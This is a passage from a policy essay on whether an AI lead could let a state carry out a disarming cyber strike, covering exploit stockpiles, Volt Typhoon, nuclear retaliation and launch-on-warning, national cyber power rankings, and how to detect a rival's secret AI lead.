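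The lags measured so far do not settle the dispute. Epoch AI's average rose from three months, for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, to four months in 2026, while AISI's range for cyber tasks fell. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays constant. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rivals can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lead means tasks about 2.4 times as long. Someone watching for an intelligence explosion would therefore learn more from how fast the leading models improve than from how many months the others lag behind.

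### From a better model to a better force

Armed forces can take years to absorb a new tool because they have to test it, train people to use it and change their plans. Ding and Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed warfare. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons a state has, and AI cannot yet speed up their production much.

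Hackers need no new factories and adopt tools quickly. Attackers were using ARTEX, for example, within about a month of its publication. But a disarming strike would also involve the commanders of bombers and missiles, who would have to trust the AI agents' information about a rival's radars. The commanders would probably want to see the agents work in several exercises first.

The rival needs time to absorb new AI as well. If the leader gets a model L months before its rival, and the two need A₁ and A₂ months respectively to put it to use, the leader's period of advantage W is

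$$W = L + A_2 - A_1$$

Suppose one state gets a model six months before its rival. If the leader's forces need 18 months to learn to use it and the rival's defenders need 12, both are ready at the same time and the leader gains no advantage. If the leader needs six months and the rival needs 24, the advantage lasts two years. A government could therefore gain more by reorganizing its cyber forces than by getting the next model a few months earlier. The same applies to the rival, whose preparation time includes how long its companies take to install fixes.

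If the period of advantage lasted six months, the 100 experts in the earlier example could prepare all 1,000 attacks in time only if they had to do 5 percent of the work or less. But the attacker could do some of the work before the period began. States can keep footholds in a rival's networks for years, as US officials say Chinese hackers have done in American infrastructure. A state could gain access with ordinary tools, wait for a much better model, and then use it to work out how to disable each network. Some footholds would also outlast the lead, until the rival's improved AI found them.

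### Exploits expire

An attacker that waits risks losing its exploits, because a zero-day usually starts to expire when someone else finds and reports the same flaw. Governments that stockpile exploits therefore want to know how often such rediscovery happens.

The best figures from before capable AI come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that the exploits and their underlying flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year.

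If a share q of the flaws becomes known in each period and the losses are independent, a stockpile that starts with N₀ exploits has this many left after t periods:

$$N_t = N_0(1-q)^t$$

The table applies this to a stockpile of 50 exploits. The rate of 10 percent a month is hypothetical.

| Time since start | Left at 5.7% a year | Left at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 49 | 27 |
| 1 year | 47 | 14 |
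| 2 years | 44 | 4 |

At the old rate, a state could build a stockpile during a short lead and still have most of it years later. But an attack that needed all 50 exploits in a stockpile would be risky, because the chance that all of them survived six months would be about 23 percent. If the state lost 10 percent of its exploits each month, it would lose nearly half its stockpile during a six-month lead and would need five new exploits in the first month to stay at 50.

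Nobody has published an estimate of the rediscovery rate in 2026, and producing one would be hard because it requires a list of flaws that somebody is keeping secret. Indirect evidence suggests the rate has risen. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that through most of 2025, people reported AI-discovered flaws in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious ones. A spy agency that had been saving any of these flaws could no longer use them against systems whose owners had installed the fixes.

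The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a clearer case of rediscovery, since Wiz and OpenAI found them independently after Calif had built exploits. A spy agency that had learned how to exploit them in July would have had about three months before the fixes. But people don't hear about stockpiled flaws that nobody else finds, so this one case can't show how often others rediscover the flaws in a stockpile.

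AI also makes exploits easier to replace. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, five new exploits a month would cost about $5,000, which is little for a state. But an exploit made this way works only until the update arrives, so it can't be used in a strike planned months ahead. And since GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, the leader's rivals could make the same exploits.

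A stockpile for a disarming strike would therefore need flaws that only the leader's models could find. These should stay secret longer than other flaws, but the rival could start finding them as soon as its models caught up. If catching up took four to seven months, the leader's best exploits might not last much longer than its lead.

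## Could the victim still strike back?

Suppose a state acted before its lead disappeared and disabled most of a rival's important networks in one day. The attack would be decisive only if the attacker could also prevent any retaliation it would find unacceptable. How hard retaliation is to prevent depends on whether it comes from hackers, conventional forces or nuclear weapons.

### Hacking back

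To hack back, a state needs operators, tools and a way into the attacker's networks, and it could still have all three after losing its own networks. Some operators may work abroad, using ordinary internet connections in a third country. The tools can be stored on a laptop kept switched off in a safe. Any footholds the state has already gained are in the attacker's networks. To prevent this retaliation, the attacker would have to cut the victim's links to the outside world, find the operators abroad, and clear its own networks of intruders beforehand.

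The best-documented case of planted access is the Chinese group Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with the NSA and the FBI in February 2024. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the mainland United States and territories such as Guam, which has large American bases. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

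The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, and feared it would do so in a crisis or war. Once inside, the group did little except return for fresh passwords, whereas spies would normally have taken more. At one organization, the intruders probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. China denies involvement.

Most of this access was to office networks, although some of the stolen passwords would also have let Volt Typhoon into industrial equipment. The agencies described only one confirmed case in which the group had moved into a control system, so it may have completed Assante and Lee's second stage at very few sites, if any.

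It is also unclear how much of the access survived. In 2025 Kristina Walter, an NSA official, said the group had "really failed" in its plan to stay hidden until it was needed, The Record reported. According to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen said in October 2026 that they had traced the group's activity from late 2023 onward and notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors and water and energy companies. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the intrusions had also affected Energy Department facilities. Walter's verdict now looks premature, though nobody has said how many of these victims the group could shut down.

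Lumen's researchers found that the group hides behind chains of hacked routers and other devices. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, and its sessions last about four hours on average. A first strike could hardly destroy this network, because most of it does not exist until the group needs it. But CISA found that the group mostly logs in with stolen passwords and rarely leaves malicious software behind. That kind of access does nothing by itself, so China would still need someone online to use it after an attack.

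In *The Cyber Gap* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that the United States lacks both the defenses and the credible deterrent to deal with this threat. They blame insecure products, old equipment and unsteady government policy. They write that American cyber operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have not meaningfully reduced China's capacity. They want the government to take measures such as making companies liable for insecure products and using AI to harden software, but they accept that China would still find ways in.

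China's footholds in American networks are a problem for the idea that an American lead in AI could be decisive. Before a disarming strike on China, the United States would have to close footholds that its own experts cannot count. If there were 300 and defenders closed 98 percent of them, six would remain. The lack of a deterrent that Ferren and colleagues describe matters less here. They mean that Washington has failed to stop China from breaking in during peacetime, which doesn't show that it would fail to respond if China cut off the power.

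Hacking back might not do enough damage to deter an attack. CSIS reports that in the Red Kraken exercise, the AI agent playing Beijing concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. A government might accept that much disruption to disarm its main rival.

### Conventional forces

Ships at sea, aircraft at foreign bases and missile crews in the field have their own fuel, weapons and radios. If they lose contact with headquarters, they act more slowly and with less information, but they can still follow the orders they already have. To stop them by hacking alone, an attacker would have to hack the weapons themselves or keep orders from reaching thousands of units by any route for the whole war. Iran, for example, kept firing missiles and drones in 2026 after the cyber operations that General Caine described.

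A cyberattack could do more to delay conventional forces than to disarm them. American troops and supplies travel largely through civilian ports, railways and airports, all of which were targets in the Red Kraken exercise, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Volt Typhoon has also got into American military installations overseas and could sabotage military systems, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*.

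Delay might be enough if the attacker wants something it can seize quickly, such as an island. The victim would keep its army but would have to retake the island, and might decide not to try. Against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor strong allies, an attacker with powerful conventional forces might even reach level 4, because those forces could win before the victim recovered. The raid on Caracas came close to this, although nobody has shown that it depended on hacking.

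### Nuclear forces

To retaliate, a nuclear-armed victim needs a usable weapon, someone with the authority to order its use, and a way to get the order to the crew. A cyberattack would have to take away at least one of these for every weapon and keep the victim from restoring it. A conventional counterattack may be useless if it comes a month late, but a nuclear one would be about as terrible then as on the first day. Since victims eventually repair their networks, a cyberattack alone could probably only delay nuclear retaliation. To prevent it, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons while the networks were down.

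Missile submarines are the hardest of the victim's forces to destroy. On patrol, they stay hidden underwater and mostly listen to the radio without transmitting, which gives hackers few ways in and reveals little about their position. Cutting off a submarine's communications might not stop it from retaliating. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

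Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that Russia and China keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker that achieved complete surprise would know where to aim. After an alert, the launchers could drive away and hide. A wave of power station failures would be a good reason to raise that alert, so the cyberattack could not begin long before the missiles arrived.

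States also keep some links for nuclear orders separate from their ordinary networks. These include special radio transmitters and aircraft that can relay orders if ground stations fail. An intruder who controlled the whole public telephone system would still have to break into or jam each of these links, and might not know how many there were.

Pimpale expects even a well-executed first strike to miss some weapons, so the attacker would need missile defenses to stop the rest. The post credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Suppose 11 of China's roughly 620 warheads survived and flew toward the United States, and the Americans fired four interceptors at each. If every shot were independent, the chance P of stopping all 11 would be

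$$P = (1 - 0.45^4)^{11} \approx 0.63$$

Even though less than 2 percent of the arsenal had survived, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be more than one in three. Decoys would make the odds worse for the attacker. With the illustrative costs used earlier for V*, where failure costs 100, a strike with a 63 percent chance of disarming the victim is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 60. Pimpale thinks AI could eventually make interceptors cheap enough to buy thousands of them. That would change the calculation, but much more through manufacturing than through hacking.

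### Could the victim's nuclear weapons stay out of it?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. If the state overturned the nuclear balance as well, it would have a strategic monopoly and could do what it liked with its rivals.

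They put a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure in the first group. For the second, they imagine AI that locates submarines and every mobile launcher, makes missile defense work, or confuses the enemy with elaborate deceptions. Most of these involve finding weapons or shooting them down. Hacking could contribute, since stolen maintenance schedules might show which submarines were in port, but it would be one source of information among many.

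The term "subnuclear" suggests that the victim would not respond to a ruined power grid with nuclear weapons, and there are good reasons to expect restraint. The victim's cities would still be standing, and it would lose them if it started a nuclear exchange. It might also need days to be sure who had attacked it. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

Some states have deliberately left open whether they would answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 included attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine reserves the right to use them if an enemy attacks facilities that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. A cyberattack could hit such facilities by accident, because civilian power plants and telephone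 networks also serve military bases. A government whose systems had failed could not easily tell whether a nuclear attack would follow.

A blackout of a few hours would almost certainly stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, as Ukraine's did, although Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. Weeks without power and clean water across a whole country could kill very large numbers of people, and nobody knows how a nuclear-armed government would respond, so an attacker would have to risk nuclear retaliation.

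### China's fear for its missiles

Some Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could threaten their country's ability to retaliate. On November 23, 2026, the *New York Times* published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers, which also drew on interviews with experts and former US officials. According to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review, the researchers fear that AI would help the United States detect, track and attack China's nuclear missiles. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that China was worried about being attacked as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or started to move.

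Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences estimated that AI and other technologies could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The estimate describes their scenario, and nobody has measured it. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that AI would change the information leaders receive, but people would still make the decision. A faster decision would help most against a launcher that was about to move, but only if the Americans had already found it.

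The review is good evidence that Chinese specialists take the danger seriously. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) rightly points out that the review does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, particularly hidden or mobile ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers everywhere also have some incentive to describe threats to their own forces.

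The studies mainly concern detection and targeting, so they are weaker evidence for a disarming cyber strike. But according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, some Chinese experts think AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The foundation also reports that Chinese experts disagree about how much AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how well remote sensing works against submarines.

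### What a fearful state might do

A state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike can spread them out, and China is doing so. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. UDN cites estimates that China's arsenal will reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Having more weapons in more places makes a first strike more likely to fail. Dispersal is the least dangerous response, but it is expensive and takes years. The rival may also see the new weapons as a threat.

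A government can also let officers launch missiles without a direct order if they lose contact with their leaders. Cutting the command links would then no longer prevent retaliation, but accidents would become more likely. A faulty software update, or a cyberattack with much smaller aims, could cut off a commander, who would then have to guess whether the country still existed. An attacker who cut the links deliberately would also cut off the only people who could tell that commander not to launch.

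The most dangerous response is to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles arrive. Let M be the harm, in the government's eyes, of launching because of a false alarm, A the harm of losing its whole arsenal unused, and s the share of the arsenal that would survive if it waited. In a simple model, launching looks better than waiting once the probability that the attack is real exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{M}{M + (1-s)A}$$

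| Share that would survive | Certainty needed if M = A | Certainty needed if M = 10A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Few governments would weigh the two mistakes equally, so the right-hand column is probably closer to how they think. In both columns, a state that expects to lose most of its weapons needs less proof before it fires. If American AI led China to believe that only a tenth of its missiles would survive, a Chinese launch could become more likely even if the AI hadn't found any of the missiles.

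China already seems to be moving in this direction. The Jamestown Foundation says China is developing early warning for a launch-on-warning posture. That gives it more reason to use AI to process the warnings. Two Chinese military institutes cautioned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and mislead commanders. A rival's hackers might also introduce false information, either deliberately or by accident while trying to blind the warning system.

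*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tentatively suggests that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident they could retaliate after a first strike. If so, the state most exposed to a disarming strike would also be the most likely to automate part of its warning system, and the least likely to wait when that system signaled an attack.

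## How can national cyber power and an emerging AI lead be measured?

A government estimating how many of its missiles would survive a first strike has to judge its rival's cyber capabilities, but it can see little of the rival's work directly. Several organizations publish rankings of national cyber power, but these rely on public information and cover far more than the ability to attack. They are better suited to showing how widely a country uses computers to pursue its goals than to revealing a sudden lead in AI.

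### Harvard's index

The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, scores 30 countries on their cyber power. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) counted seven objectives: watching domestic groups, defending national networks, controlling information, gathering foreign intelligence, helping domestic industry, shaping international rules and technical standards, and wrecking an enemy's infrastructure. It objected to the common view that cyber power means only the last of these. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) scored an eighth objective, amassing wealth, which includes theft and ransomware.

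For each objective, the researchers give a state one score for capability and another for intent. The 2022 edition has 29 capability indicators, such as the number of military cyber staff and the number of operations that others have publicly blamed on the state. The researchers put each indicator on a common scale running from the lowest of the 30 states to the highest, then average the indicators that bear on an objective. They judge intent from published strategies, official statements and known operations. If C̄ₒ is the average capability for objective o and Iₒ is the intent score, between 0 and 1, the total score S is

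$$S = \sum_{o=1}^{8} \bar{C}_o\, I_o$$

Suppose a state scores 80 for offensive capability. With an intent score of 0.8, it gets 64 points for that objective (80 × 0.8). If it publishes nothing about its plans and scores only 0.2 for intent, it gets 16 points, although its capability is the same.

The United States came first and China second in both editions of the index. Russia overtook Britain for third place in 2022, largely because outsiders had publicly reported more Russian operations, so a state can rise in the index when more of its operations are exposed. Vietnam climbed from 20th to 8th because its intent ranking rose from 16th to 3rd, while its capability stayed about the same.

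Israel's ranking shows most clearly how much the index depends on public data. Israel ranked 11th in 2020, according to Schneier on Security's *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020), and 19th in 2022. The 2022 edition ranks it 23rd of 30 for offensive capability, below Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland. Yet Israel reportedly helped to build Stuxnet and had access to Tehran's camera and phone networks for years. Israel's secrecy almost certainly made it rank too low, as Voo and colleagues suspected from the start.

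Iran rose from 22nd to 10th in the index. Part of its gain came from a new objective, amassing wealth, whose only capability indicator was a count of publicly known attacks carried out for money. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero. Well-known ransomware gangs reportedly work from Russia, but it scored zero because the index left out ties between criminals and the state.

The researchers acknowledge that they had to estimate the number of military cyber staff for nine of the 30 countries. Experts also told them that the 2020 edition had counted crude and sophisticated attacks equally, and they replied that they could not measure the difference with public data. This is a serious gap when assessing the risk of a disarming strike, which would take a few extremely difficult operations rather than many easy ones.

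### Tiers and commitments

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, relies more on expert judgment. IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) devotes a chapter to each of 15 states. The chapter on Britain, for example, describes world-class strengths in security and intelligence, built around the NCSC and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower* (2021) lists the seven categories that the institute used:

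- strategy and doctrine
- governance, command and control
- core cyber-intelligence capability
- cyber empowerment and dependence, roughly how much a country gains from digital technology and relies on it
- cyber security and resilience
- global leadership in cyberspace affairs
- offensive cyber capability

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* sorts states into three tiers. The first tier is for states with world-leading strengths in every category, and only the United States qualified. The second is for states that lead the world in some categories, and contains Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia. States in the third tier have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others.

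Greg Austin of IISS attributed the American lead over China mainly to the US digital economy and also mentioned intelligence sharing with allies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world’s dominant power in cyberspace*. The institute thought American offensive capability was "probably more developed" than any other country's but that its full potential "remains largely undemonstrated", Breaking Defense reported. The first-tier placing is therefore good evidence that the United States is strong in many areas, but weak evidence about how much damage it could do. The operations in Venezuela and Iran have since revealed a little more about its offensive capability.

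The table compares the two assessments.

| State | Belfer rank, 2020 | Belfer rank, 2022 | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | First |
| China | 2 | 2 | Second |
| Britain | 3 | 4 | Second |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | Second |
| Israel | 11 | 19 | Second |
| Vietnam | 20 | 8 | Third |
| Iran | 22 | 10 | Third |

The Belfer Center's 2022 ranking and the IISS assessment both put the United States first, but they disagree about the order below the great powers. Belfer ranks Vietnam and Iran well above Israel, while IISS puts them a tier below it. The IISS order is more believable for a question about attacks, because its experts could consider a country's reputation for attacks even though governments never confirm it. OODA Loop's *Don't rely on tiered rankings to measure cyber power* says that readers cannot check the IISS assumptions because the institute did not spell them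 out. It also notes that the United States, the only first-tier country, has suffered some of the most notable breaches.

A second IISS volume, from 2023, added ten states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. The volume did not reassess the United States or China, so the institute's comparison of the two predates capable AI agents.

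The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes a Global Cybersecurity Index that measures how committed governments are to protecting their own networks. It relies on governments' own assessments, and no government would tell the United Nations how many exploits it had stockpiled. In the 2018 edition, which covered 193 countries, Britain came first, Lithuania fourth and Malaysia eighth, while China and Russia were both outside the top ten. Those results are reasonable for an index of commitment, because a country can pass good laws and train response teams without having any offensive hackers. The 2024 edition put 46 countries in the top of its five tiers, so it cannot identify a leader.

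All three assessments evaluate countries one at a time, but decisive cyber superiority is a relationship between two states. The United States might be able to disable Iran's networks but not China's, and a single score for American cyber power would not show this difference.

### Why a lead is hard to prove or disprove

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted in response to the IISS report that the real test of a cyber capability is using it, not just possessing it. But a state could try to disarm a particular rival only once, and the result would come too late for the rival to learn from it.

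Nuclear weapons are easier to demonstrate than cyber capabilities. When India tested several in 1998, instruments around the world recorded the explosions, and India could still build more. Revealing an exploit wastes it, as Gartzke objected, and even if AI made exploits easy to replace, one working exploit would prove very little. A state could prove that it had reached level 3, simultaneous disruption, only by revealing its footholds in most of its rival's important networks, and the rival would then close them.

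A state could partly prove its cyber capabilities by writing a report on each flaw it discovers and publishing the report's hash, a short string computed from the text that does not reveal what the text says. Once the flaw is fixed, the state could release the report, and anyone could check that it matches the hash. This would prove that the state knew about the flaw when it published the hash, but not that it had used the flaw to get into a network or could do any damage there.

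A state that wants to reassure its rivals faces a harder problem, because it would have to prove that it has no stockpile of exploits. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they could easily miss thousands of exploits stored on a memory card. The state could also open one laboratory to inspectors and keep the exploits in another.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge a state's cyber power from what it says or leaves unsaid. A weak state may claim more capability than it has in order to deter an attack, while a strong one may hide its capabilities so that they keep working. Skingsley (2023), in *Offensive cyber operations*, observes that secrecy around national strategies had until recently held back informed public discussion. Officials who want a bigger budget also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's capabilities, and the public can seldom check their claims.

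### Signs of an AI lead

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, think that academic papers, patents and commercial activity usually give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which developments matter. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers. The policymakers had too little contact with the researchers. They had also assumed that China could not compete without the best chips, when Chinese engineers were tailoring their software to get more out of weaker ones.

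A secret government hacking program would publish much less than DeepSeek did, so analysts would need other evidence. The most direct evidence comes from independent tests of models, such as AISI's, but only the testers and those they choose to tell see the full results. Testers can examine only models that a developer has released or handed over, and a developer could hand over a weakened version. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models the public cannot use, so the true gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than it looks.

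Anthropic's lead can also look huge or almost nonexistent depending on which test an analyst uses. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, skeptics often argue that Mythos improved only modestly on earlier models on most benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5 did as well or better after accounting for cost. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos exploited 21 flaws to run arbitrary code, while GPT-5.5 did so with only two.

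Computing capacity reserved for security work would show how much searching and testing a state could do. Satellites can spot large data centers, and their cooling equipment gives a clue to how much power they use. But only the operators and their customers know what the chips are doing, and the same chips can serve chatbot users or search for software flaws. The runs against Zero Energy were so cheap that a government could hide thousands of them in an ordinary cloud computing bill. A search of all the software a large country uses would be easier to notice.

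An unexplained surge in patches could mean that a state was repairing its own networks before attacking someone else's. Anyone can watch fixes to open-source software, but only the maker and the recipients would know about private fixes for an army. In 2026 a surge has an obvious innocent explanation, since companies everywhere are using AI to find flaws. A great deal of discovery in China might also produce few public patches because, as it-daily's *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?* points out, Chinese law sends newly found flaws to the authorities before anyone discloses them. It would be much more suspicious than a surge if one government's networks received a fix months before anyone else had heard of the flaw.

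Security companies, cloud providers and victims are the most likely to notice a rise in zero-day attacks, because they investigate break-ins. A surge would show that somebody had plenty of zero-days and was willing to use them up, though it might be hard to tell whether that was a state or a criminal group. A state planning a disarming strike would probably save its best exploits, so a year with few reported attacks should not reassure its rival much. The count also depends on the share of attacks that defenders detect. If AI helped them notice 20 percent of zero-day attacks instead of 10 percent, reports would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

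How quickly a country patches its software would indicate how well it could protect itself from cyber retaliation. Companies such as Censys can measure this from outside, but old software and differences in hosting distort comparisons between countries, as they did with the PHP flaws of October 2026. Scans also miss isolated military networks. A government could get a much better figure by timing how quickly its own ministries patch in an exercise, but it would have little reason to publish a bad result and might keep a good one secret.

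The movement of experts into secret work could give the earliest warning, because a government has to recruit people before it has anything to test. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He guessed that the physicists who wrote them were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Colleagues and journal editors might likewise notice if well-known security researchers stopped publishing and speaking at conferences. But they could easily mistake the reason, because AI companies also hire such people and keep their work secret for commercial reasons.

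Even if read correctly, these signs don't measure how well a state's forces could use what they had. Aaron Estes, a former American defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. Published adoption statistics mostly cover civilians. Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI use, at 28 percent of people compared with 61 percent in Singapore, but that gap doesn't show that Singapore has the stronger cyber force.

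### Adding up weak evidence

Since no single sign would prove much, an analyst would have to combine several. Let P be the analyst's initial estimate of the chance that a rival has a large secret lead. If each sign is r times as likely to appear when there is such a lead as when there is not, and k independent signs appear, the new estimate P′ follows from

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P}\, r^k$$

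Suppose P is 5 percent and r is 4. One sign raises the estimate to 17 percent, two raise it to 46 percent and three to 77 percent. Three signs, each weak by itself, could therefore move a government from mild concern to believing that its rival probably had a secret lead.

But the signs are rarely independent. When a company releases a powerful open-weight model, defenders find more flaws, criminals use more zero-days and security experts change jobs, all within a few months. An analyst who treated these as three independent signs would arrive at 77 percent, although the evidence might justify 17 percent or less.

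Not seeing a sign would change the estimate less. Suppose the sign appears 40 percent of the time when a rival has a secret lead and 10 percent of the time when it does not, so r is again 4. If the analyst looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the estimate falls only from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. Finding a sign that is easy to miss can therefore raise the estimate much more than failing to find it lowers the estimate.

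Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest another method, in which scientists and engineers try to build what a rival might build, under the rival's constraints. This could show what is feasible and requires no access to the rival's secrets. They warn that such exercises fail when participants know too little about the rival and end up making the choices they themselves would make.

### The Chinese answer to Mythos

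On June 24, 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the large cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology (Qihoo 360), presented what he called the "Chinese Mythos" at a conference in Beijing. The company is under US sanctions (Page, 2026). Zhou announced Tulongfeng, which searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defense. He said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026).

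The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones. He thought China could make up for this by organizing several AI agents well. Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) summarizes his argument as preferring a team of specialized agents to a single "superpower" AI.

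Zhou's admission is more believable than the rest of the announcement because it did not help him sell anything, but the figure means little without a unit. If he meant the length of task that models can complete, and that length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a gap of 20 to 30 percent would put Chinese models only about one and a half to two and a half months behind. In AISI's tests, the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking.

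The main evidence was Zhou's statement that Tulongfeng had flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities. ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, adds that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. The rest may still be real, since checking takes time. But a count of flaws doesn't show how serious they are or whether the tool can exploit them, and confirmation by the Chinese government is not independent.

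TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* says that nobody can independently verify 360's claims. According to tportal, James Griffiths, a former GCHQ employee, agreed that the claims could not yet be confirmed and thought the announcement might be a show of strength. He read it as a warning that if other countries used such tools against China, China would use its own against them.

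Outsiders had been able to check a little of what the company said earlier in the year. In April, Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, reviewed a series of its Chinese-language announcements. The company said its AI had found about 1,000 vulnerabilities, some of them at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. SecurityWeek highlighted the company's claim that an AI agent took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. It also highlighted a claim about a flaw at the core of Windows, which Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with discovering. Several teams can find the same flaw, so the company may not have lied, but Microsoft's crediting of other researchers is a good reason to doubt the company's other claims.

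Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2026) that even if the company had overstated some of its results, they suggested that the underlying capabilities were maturing. He thought its system was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the search for flaws, than to an agent like Mythos that can do the whole job. He said this before the June announcement, but nothing Zhou reportedly showed there contradicts it.

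Another Chinese release that month was much easier to judge. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 13, and within days the American security company Semgrep had tested how well the model detected vulnerabilities, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. On certain tasks, the model scored in roughly the same range as one of Anthropic's Claude models. AISI and CAISI later ran their own tests. Foreign governments therefore knew far more about GLM-5.2 than about the tool that 360 presented as a national deterrent.

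American claims deserve the same scrutiny. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* points out that Anthropic extrapolated its "thousands" of serious flaws from 198 manually reviewed reports. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90 percent of them. The sample is large enough, because if it were random, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 86 and 94 percent. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic chose the reports and paid the reviewers. But outsiders such as Mozilla and AISI have also used the model and confirmed some of its abilities, whereas 360's claim had no comparable support.

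At most, the Chinese announcement is evidence that the company can find flaws, an early part of level 1. It doesn't show that the company could get into a defended network, let alone disable one. Benincasa thought that Chinese reporting law might matter more than any comparison between the two systems. If most of the 3,432 flaws were real and unknown to the software makers, Chinese intelligence could have gained a large stockpile from a tool much weaker than Mythos. Outsiders could look for 360's name in the credits that software makers publish with their fixes, but if it rarely appeared, they could not tell whether the flaws were trivial or the government had kept them secret.

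## Does fear of a rival's lead make states race?

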